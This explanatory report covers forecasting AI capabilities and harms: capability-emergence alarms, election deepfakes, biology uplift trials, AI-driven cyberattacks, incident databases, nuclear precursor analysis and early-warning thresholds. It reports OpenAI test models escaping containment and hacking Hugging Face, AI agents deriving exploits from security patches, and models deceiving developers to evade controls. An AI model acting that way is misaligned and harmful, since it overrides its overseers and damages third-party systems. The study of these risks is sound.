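All these forecasts extend a curve across many models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) instead tried to predict when a single model would acquire an ability during training. The ability was induction, which means noticing that a sequence has appeared before and copying what came next. Models acquire it abruptly, while their overall loss declines smoothly.

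Howe trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting values. Before a model can do induction, one of its components has to learn to look at the previous token. Howe measured that component throughout training and issued an alarm when its score passed a fixed level. Induction followed about 975 steps later, or roughly 15% of the training run. Howe used half the models to set a 300-step range around that forecast, and induction appeared within the range in all 15 of the others. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order in which the models learned induction equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of notice because the loss didn't move until the ability was already emerging.

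To count false alarms, Howe tested the alarm on models that would never learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and five had too few layers for induction. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. All ten false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early trace of the copying behaviour at the same moment.

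The 975-step rule held for a wider model and a new language, but halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the delay between the alarm and induction. Howe replaced the rule with a proportion, in which induction arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounds, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore predicts induction at around step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. In a final test with another learning rate, fixed in advance, all five models fell within the range.

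Howe acknowledges that this monitoring does not yet work for the largest models. The research covers one ability in small models, most of them trained on artificial languages, and researchers already knew which component to watch. Nobody knows the equivalent component for most of the abilities that worry regulators. A frontier company also trains each big model only once, so it has no set of near-identical runs on which to tune an alarm. In a separate experiment, the monitor that was best at avoiding false alarms under familiar conditions failed worst when Howe changed the training method. Howe thinks the most practical step for companies is to train some models that cannot acquire a given ability, because without them nobody can measure how often an alarm is false.

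## Whether growing capability leads to growing harm

A regulator could forecast capabilities perfectly and still misjudge the harm, because someone who wants to do damage with AI usually faces several obstacles, and a better model may remove only some of them.

Suppose an attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed. The table shows how the whole attack's chance of success rises as AI makes each stage more likely to succeed.

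| Success rate at each stage AI helps with | AI helps with all ten stages | AI helps with nine, and the tenth stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| **80%** | 11% | 0.13% |
| **95%** | 60% | 0.63% |

In the last column, the attack almost always fails, however good the model gets at the other nine stages. If AI also raised the success rate of the tenth stage to 95%, the attack's chance of success would increase from 0.63% to 60%.

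The amount of harm also depends on the number of attempts. If criminals try a million times a year, even a 0.1% success rate produces 1,000 successful attacks, and the total rises visibly as models improve. If only ten people try, a 0.1% success rate will probably produce no successful attacks, and a 60% rate will produce about six.

Harm can increase with capability in two ways. In a **smooth relation**, recorded harm grows along with capability, so small early harms give some warning of larger ones. In a **stepped relation**, little or no harm appears until the last obstacle to it is gone, and then it rises quickly.

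### Elections: many fakes, little measurable effect

In 2024, 72 countries with 3.7 billion voters held elections. Many people predicted a "deepfake deluge", a flood of realistic AI-made recordings and images of things that never happened. The technology was good enough to produce them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in January of that year, Democrats in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a clone of the US president's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

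*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) reports that experts later agreed most fears about AI's effects on democracy had not materialised. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) likewise describes deceptive use of generative AI as more limited than researchers expected, with several important exceptions.

Those are expert judgements, but Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) counted deepfakes in a later election. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, they ran a detector over 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and it classed 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common but attracted more engagement.

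The most likely explanation is that making a convincing fake was never the hardest part of swinging an election. A propagandist also has to get people to see the fake, believe it and vote differently because of it, and a better image generator does little to change votes. Political campaigns did adopt AI, but often to produce ordinary propaganda in bulk. *Generative Propaganda* found a wider range of uses in Taiwan and India than journalists and fact-checkers had expected.

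So far, harm appears to have risen gradually and very little as capability has grown. A regulator who waited for harm before acting would have lost little, at least on deceptive fakes. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024, the month after the robocall, that existing law covered cloned voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million.

Two things complicate this verdict. First, research cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) suggests that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters see a candidate. A gradual loss of trust leaves no incident to record. Second, the warnings may have prevented some harm. In May 2024, for example, India's election commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. We don't know how many more would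 have spread otherwise.

### Biology: ahead along the way, level at the finish

The fear in biology is that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Test scores gave some reason for this fear. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

Novices with AI also do very well on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of these tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed.

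Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on what was then the largest trial of its kind, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the control group could use only the internet. Everyone worked independently for eight weeks on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

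| Completed the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast by experts and superforecasters** | 27% | 12% |
| **Result** | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. But the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked.

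The trial comes closest to testing whether the precautionary safeguards that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were needed. It included models from the Opus 4 series with their safety classifiers switched off. The result suggests that Anthropic acted before the danger was large. Acting then could still have been right, because the range of estimates includes a more than doubled chance of success, and the danger might have become large within a few more models.

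If the novices were held back by a lack of hands-on skill, better text from a better model might not help them much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice also held them back. On one core task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 finished, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate among people with a good plan was 41% rather than 21%.

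Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for the task. If a newer model had given all of them a workable plan, and 41% had still succeeded in the laboratory, 25 people would have finished instead of 12. This estimate assumes that the people with bad plans were as capable in the laboratory as the others. It also covers a single task, and measuring how much newer models help would require another trial.

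*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse in any case, because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. Both analyses come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so they don't independently support each other.

The evidence favours a stepped relation, though not conclusively. There was better progress at most stages but no gain at the end, as one would expect if a few obstacles still blocked the way. A regulator watching only for biological attacks would see none, whether one obstacle remained or five.

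That regulator needs to measure the obstacles directly, but trials are slow. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. One of its organisers, writing for METR, recommends a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests used in between. The proposal works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model. Between trials, regulators could also check whether each new model still makes the mistakes that stopped the 2025 novices.

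### Cyber: attacks have followed capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said the model's abilities "could reshape cybersecurity". Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that important software could be repaired before attackers had anything comparable.

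The decision rested on a demonstrated capability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound powerful, but several partners compete with it and would have little reason to support an exaggeration. The inference from capability to harm is weaker, because a flaw that a defender finds first may never lead to an attack.

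Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest security updates.

Threat reports from 2026 allow a comparison:

- **May.** Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working "zero-day" exploit, meaning an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals' own errors probably hindered its use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
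- **September.** Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported in *The Record*. That is an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.
- **13 November.** The FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool meant for testing security, since at least August. Their targets included organisations in finance, healthcare, energy and government.
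- **16 November.** Google said it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human involved, for the first time. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the system compared an application's code before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, then wrote an attack and ran it.
- **24 November.** The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

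Four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks by AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack* (2026) describes another case, in which attackers using an AI tool planted malicious code on three of an internet provider's servers within 13 minutes.

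The NCSC's forecast has held up well, probably because the agency specified how capability would lead to harm. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency says that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks are new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Google also attributes the year's increase mainly to faster attacks on known flaws. But it counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, against a monthly average of 8 in 2025, so the more dramatic fear, about previously unknown flaws, may still prove right.

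These records suggest that harm rises smoothly, though steeply, with capability. *AI Hacking Incidents* separates attacks in which AI did some of the attacking from those in which it only helped a person prepare. By its count, AI did some of the attacking in none of the incidents in 2024, 16% of those in 2025 and 45% of those in 2026 up to mid-November. The criminals' flawed attempt in May also came months before the fully automated attacks, and a regulator could have learned from it. Someone could still argue that harm rises in a sudden step, and the title of Google's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), refers to "a significant threshold".

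A regulator watching only for harm would therefore have received real but late warnings about cyberattacks. The FBI's alert came about three months after the first known use of ARTEX. At the current rate, the best models' time horizon grows by almost 80% in that time.

### Why the link differs

The best model's abilities can be a poor guide to current harm, partly because attackers may not have access to it. The NCSC attributes the recent attacks largely to freely available hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have stopped attackers who were using something else. Regulators would learn more about near-term attacks from the models criminals can easily get, and could use the best restricted models to see what may be coming. Defenders have until criminals can easily get models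 with the same abilities to prepare.

Attackers' incentives affect how often they attack. A cybercriminal can make money from each success, try thousands of targets and lose little when an attempt fails. Far fewer people want to cause an epidemic, and a failed attempt could expose them or make them ill. This is one reason to expect a smoother record of incidents in cyber than in biology, even if models improved equally fast at both.

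Defenders have the same tools but may not be able to act on what they find. Anthropic says that Glasswing's partners now find flaws faster than anyone can verify, disclose and repair them. The NCSC's chief technology officer has warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Attackers can also study each update for clues to the flaw it fixes, as the automated system that Google discovered did. A software company that repairs its products faster could therefore expose customers who are slow to install the repairs.

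David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting cyber capabilities depends on defenders gaining more than attackers, so it is weaker if he is right.

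## What incident counts can and cannot show

Google and the NCSC learn about cyberattacks partly by investigating them. No agency investigates most other AI harms, so people who want to know how common they are usually turn to one of two public databases, both of which depend heavily on news reports.

### How the databases count

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts submissions from the public, and human editors decide what to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't rule on whether each allegation is true. If a second newspaper covers the event, or a victim sues, they add the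 new document to the existing entry.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have), and events that were neither.

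The two methods give very different totals. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the AI Incident Database listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database's total for all of 2025.

Definitions of an incident also differ. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database can count it as a near harm. If a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the database usually leaves the event out because a built-in safeguard worked. The OECD has a separate category for events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus definition.

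The OECD monitor can also count one event several times. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to log later articles as a separate event. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face has at least three entries: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) from 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) from 28 July, and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) from 23 August. The third entry also covers cases at Meta and Anthropic.

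### Why a count is not a rate

In the Newsweek opinion piece *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) cites the rise in recorded incidents from 233 to 362 as evidence that is "hard to dismiss". But the rise could come from more harm, better reporting or wider use of AI.

Changes in how harms are recorded could alone produce a rise of this size. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) divides the path from a harm to a database entry into four filters: detection, attribution to AI, reporting and capture by the database. If each filter passes half of the harms that reach it, one in sixteen enters the database. If each filter passed 56% instead, the count would rise by 57% with no change in the amount of harm.

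The filters also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media will probably be recorded. A case of biased decision-making may appear only if someone goes to court, and governments may keep terrorism cases secret. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often harm occurs, partly because the media prefer surprising or controversial stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, reports that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

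Press attention could raise or lower the incident count. Interest in AI leads the press to report more incidents, but as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would once have made the news.

Incident counts also don't account for how much AI is used. According to ComplexDiscovery, the AI Index found that generative AI had reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of surveyed firms were using AI. If use grew by more than 55% between 2024 and 2025, recorded incidents per use fell even though the count rose.

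The available estimates of the incident rate look less alarming than the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, finds that an index of incidents has fallen relative to a measure of AI use. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that incidents are stable as a share of AI-related news events. In a survey for the AI Index, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although among those that had any, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

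None of these figures shows that AI is getting safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that underreporting probably affects its incident data heavily, and if underreporting grew, the rate would appear to fall. The OECD's denominator is the amount of news about AI, which can grow much faster or slower than the use of AI. The survey measures how many organisations noticed an incident, and some may not have looked for one.

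Researchers can correct for some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows methods from disease surveillance. Its demonstration model divides incidents by the estimated number of people exposed, adjusts for reporting delays of days or months, and uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. The corrections depend on the exposure estimate, and AI companies have much better usage data than outsiders do.

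Regulators need both the incident rate and the total. The rate is the better guide to whether a product is becoming safer. The total matters more for deciding how much to spend on police or victim support, because a fraud victim is no better off if millions of other people used the same model harmlessly.

### What a clean record rules out

Incident counts are least useful for disasters that have never happened. Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, n years without a disaster rule out a value of p only if (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05. The highest annual probability not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

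| Years without a disaster | Highest annual probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| **3** | 63% |
| **10** | 26% |
| **30** | 9.5% |
| **59** | 5% |
| **299** | 1% |

Three years without a disaster can't rule out that one is more likely than not in the next year. To rule out a 5% annual risk from incident counts alone, a government would have to wait 59 years without a disaster, and the models would be very different long before then.

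The risk may be far below 63%, since a risk of zero fits the same record even better. But the record hardly distinguishes between the estimates people actually hold. Someone who puts the annual risk at 1% would give three clean years a probability of 97%, and someone who puts it at 5% would give them 86%. The clean record favours the first estimate by a factor of only 1.13, so neither person has much reason to change their mind.

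Counting uses instead of years doesn't solve the problem. A billion uses without a disaster rule out a probability above about three in a billion per use. But at three in a billion, the next billion uses would still have a 95% chance of producing at least one disaster.

### Harms common enough to count

Incident data work well when a harm is frequent, each case is mild enough for society to absorb, and someone also records how much people are exposed to the risk. Aviation is the standard example. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, after decades of improvements in safety systems and training.

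The US Navy publishes both the count and the rate of its aviation mishaps. Naval Safety Command (2025) lists 12 mishaps of the most serious class in the 2025 fiscal year, or 1.60 per 100,000 flight hours. The ten-year averages were 10.8 mishaps and 1.32 per 100,000 hours. The count was 11% above average, but this understates the change because the Navy flew fewer hours than average. The rate was 21% above average.

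With so few events, even a 21% increase could be chance. Random variation in a count of N independent events is about √N, so a count that averages ten a year will often be three higher or lower. If a harm happens 800 times one year and 880 times the next, the random variation in the difference is √(800 + 880), or about 41, and the rise of 80 is about twice that. A regulator therefore needs roughly 800 cases a year to detect a 10% increase with reasonable confidence.

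Some AI harms are common enough for incident counts to be useful. Self-driving car crashes are a good candidate because operators can log every crash and every mile. Fraud is another, if banks record when AI was involved. For these harms, a regulator could learn from failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, without risking a catastrophe while it waited.

Even frequent harms can go uncounted, though, because an incident database records only specific events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Surveying the same children over several years would probably detect such harms better than any incident database.

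### Measuring near misses in nuclear power

Near misses provide evidence about disasters that are too rare to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed method for using them, the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The programme estimates how close each event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the steps:

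1. Plant operators send the NRC reports of certain equipment failures, unplanned shutdowns and other events, as the law requires.
2. A national laboratory screens the reports and discards about 85% of them.
3. Analysts enter the remaining failures into a computer model of the plant. The model estimates the probability that the other safeguards would also have failed and let the core be damaged.
4. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if this probability is at least about one in a million, although some events face a higher cut-off. At one in a thousand, the event is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

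Suppose, to simplify, that a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred when needed. If one fails during an emergency, the chance that the other two will also fail is one in 10,000. Even if no serious harm results, the event scores 10⁻⁴, which NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls an "important" precursor. For equipment that was broken when no emergency occurred, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

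The NRC's list of significant precursors shows how much information an accident count would miss. The last column adds up the probabilities of the events in each period to give a rough estimate of how many accidents they would have caused on average.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **1980–1989** | 12 | 0.044 |
| **1990–1999** | 3 | 0.011 |
| **2000–2009** | 1 | 0.006 |
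| **2010–2024** | 0 | 0 |

None of these events damaged a core, so a count of accidents would be zero for all four periods. The precursors suggest that the danger from the most serious events fell by about three quarters between the 1980s and the 1990s.

Simply counting precursors would be misleading, because some are far more serious than others. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors could therefore halve while the risk barely changed.

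A precursor at a plant is also a poor predictor of whether that plant will have an accident. On 23 April 1978, relief valves at the second reactor at Three Mile Island failed to close properly after a shutdown. Eleven months later, a different valve stuck open at the same reactor during the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. The NRC set up the programme after that accident, although a review committee had recommended studying precursors in 1978. By contrast, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio appears on the list four times between 1980 and 2002, and none of those events damaged the core. This is unsurprising, because even the most serious of the four had only about a 1% chance of doing so.

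The NRC's method would be difficult to copy for AI. The NRC has a detailed model of each plant and knows which safeguards stand between a fault and an accident. Nobody has such a model for an AI system that pursues the wrong goal, and the remaining safeguards may include luck or the system's lack of ability. Researchers could start with misuse, where the stages of an attack are better understood, and record how many stages succeeded and what stopped the rest.

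### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). How to categorise the event is open to dispute. The OECD monitor automatically classifies it as an incident with realised harm, on the grounds that it disrupted critical infrastructure. On Amodei's reading, it was a near miss, which fits the facts better because the disclosed damage was limited.

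People also disagree about what went wrong. OpenAI called the event "unprecedented" and "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' ability. He expects people to see the incident as an inflection point. Amodei thinks treating the incident as one company's failure would be a mistake, since similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

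Others blame OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer there, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She thinks the talk of rogue machines absolves the company while making its products look powerful. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, attributes the incident to sloppiness and sees no surprising new capability. An article in Lawfare argues that the company's account is more revealing than the models' behaviour, because the account doesn't describe the failure as negligence.

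Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. The title of a Foundation for American Innovation commentary calls the incident a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow used that term for failures that should be expected in complex, tightly connected systems even when people are careful.

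The capability and carelessness explanations are compatible. A company could test a weaker model carelessly without affecting anyone else, but Saxe argues that models are now capable enough for such mistakes to reach real systems. If Khlaaf is right, inspections and engineering standards would prevent many repeats, but each remaining lapse would still do more harm as models improve. Similar incidents at other companies suggest that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but that could be because carelessness is widespread.

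The NRC avoids some of this argument by assessing danger separately from blame. The precursor programme includes every relevant failure, whoever caused it, while a separate process assesses the operators' mistakes. An AI regulator could similarly ask which safeguards were left when the attack ended, and how likely they were to hold, before deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent.

### What developers must now report

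Reporting laws could supply evidence that the news doesn't, but the first ones concentrate on severe events.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers

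- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can include a near miss. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so this law would have required OpenAI to report it only if it met the conditions on deception.

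New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. The Code of Practice is somewhat broader, because it asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

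These laws have not yet given the public a usable data series. California must publish an anonymised annual summary, but only from January 2027. New York's law takes effect that same month. The EU's AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

Even when summaries appear, they may contain few cases. American nuclear operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC identified 10 precursors that year, none of them close to an accident. If operators had reported only deaths, injuries and core damage, the NRC would have had almost nothing to analyse. California's thresholds are closer to that narrower standard, so its summaries could show zero incidents for years and still be weak evidence that the risks are low. Lawmakers could make the reports far more useful by including safeguard failures that hurt nobody, and by requiring companies to report how much people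 use their models so that regulators can calculate incident rates.

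## Where to set the threshold for action

Even with better incident reports and capability tests, regulators would have to decide how bad a reading must be before they act. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1990s by studying currency and banking crises. These crises are rare enough to be hard to predict, but dozens of countries together have had enough of them for economists to count a threshold's correct warnings and false alarms.

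### Counting signals

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a method called the **signals approach**. An economist chooses an indicator, such as a country's exports, sets a threshold, and treats each crossing of it as a signal that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. Each period in the record is then a hit, a false alarm, a missed crisis or a correct absence of a signal.

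Economists who use this method often compare indicators by their **noise-to-signal ratio**, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1, because it is as likely to signal in a quiet period as before a crisis. The hypothetical AI regulator with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a ratio of 0.125.

A signal multiplies the odds of a crisis by the inverse of this ratio. The hypothetical regulator faced 10 dangerous months and 190 quiet ones, so the odds before any warning were 10 to 190. A warning multiplies them by 8, giving 80 to 190, or 8 to 19. This matches the regulator's record of 8 hits and 19 false alarms.

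The noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate, is a poor guide to where the threshold should go. Suppose one threshold gives a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 16%, and a stricter one gives 10% and 1%. The stricter threshold halves the ratio from 0.2 to 0.1 but misses nine crises out of ten. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, therefore treat a ratio below 1 as necessary but not sufficient for an indicator to be useful.

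The signals approach had mixed success with later crises. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison found that a version of it did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, a later article by Edison confirmed that the method could identify vulnerable countries, but it gave many false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would come.

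### Every threshold on one curve

A **ROC curve** (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots an indicator's hit rate on the vertical axis against its false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. A useless indicator gives a diagonal line, because its hit rate and false alarm rate rise equally. A perfect indicator has a point in the top left corner, where it catches every crisis and raises no false alarms. The area under the curve summarizes performance in one number, from 0.5 for a useless indicator to 1 for a perfect one.

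*Evaluating EWIs* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, explains the curve using British data. Its indicator is the **credit-to-GDP gap**, which is the total credit owed by households and firms, as a percentage of GDP, minus that percentage's long-term trend. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 140%, the gap is 10 percentage points. Britain had banking crises in 1991 and 2007, and BIS looked for a signal in the three years before each.

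| Threshold for the gap | Crises with a signal beforehand | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 9 points** | 2 of 2 | More than at 9 |
| **9 points** | 2 of 2 | Some |
| **Between 9 and 11.5 points** | 2 of 2 | Fewer than at 9 |
| **Just above 11.5 points** | 1 of 2 (misses 2007) | Fewer still |

For Britain alone, 11.5 gives the fewest false alarms of any threshold that catches both crises, but only because the gap happened to reach about that level before 2007. If the gap peaked at 11 before the next crisis, a threshold of 11.5 would miss it. BIS's preferred threshold of 9 leaves more room for error but gives more false alarms.

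With two crises, the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The curve also doesn't show which point to choose. BIS says policymakers' preferences are unknown, so it assumes they want the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises. The two-thirds minimum rules out thresholds so strict that they miss too many crises, but setting it there is itself a judgement about how bad it is to miss one.

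### Putting a weight on each error

Alessi and Detken made that judgement explicit with a loss function:

loss = θ × missed-crisis rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate.

The missed-crisis rate is the share of pre-crisis periods without a signal, or 1 minus the hit rate. The weight θ (theta) runs from 0 to 1, and a policymaker who cares more about missed crises sets it higher.

A policymaker can always ignore the indicator. Someone who never acts misses every crisis and has a loss of θ, and someone who always acts has a loss of 1 − θ. The better of these is the benchmark, so Alessi and Detken define an indicator's **usefulness** as

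min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss.

For the invented AI regulator, which misses 20% of dangerous months and has a false alarm rate of 10%, the results are:

| θ | Loss with the indicator | Loss without it | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.11 | 0.10 (never act) | −0.01 |
| **0.5** | 0.15 | 0.50 (either) | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.19 | 0.10 (always act) | −0.09 |

Although the indicator has a noise-to-signal ratio of only 0.125, a policymaker who is much more worried about false alarms than missed crises does better by never acting, and one with the opposite priorities does better by always acting. Alessi and Detken found the same pattern in real data when they tested 89 indicators on 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2007, looking for asset price booms that ended in unusually weak growth. The best indicators helped only policymakers who gave fairly similar weight to false alarms and missed crises.

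They thought most central bankers had a θ below 0.5. A central banker who misses a boom can cut interest rates and provide emergency lending afterwards, but one who ends a boom because of a false alarm faces public anger. Even a correct warning may bring criticism, since nobody sees the crisis that didn't happen. AI regulators would face similar incentives if they held back a popular model. But they might be less able to repair the damage if they failed to act, which is a reason for them to use a higher θ than central bankers do.

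### Rates or individual errors?

The loss function above compares two rates, which can be misleading when crises are rare. The invented regulator had 19 quiet months for every dangerous one, so a policymaker who set θ at 0.5 to be even-handed would be treating one missed dangerous month as 19 times as bad as a false alarm in one quiet month.

Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, corrected for this by including the base rate. His version gives a weight μ (mu) to each missed event and 1 − μ to each false alarm:

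loss = μ × (missed events ÷ all periods) + (1 − μ) × (false alarms ÷ all periods).

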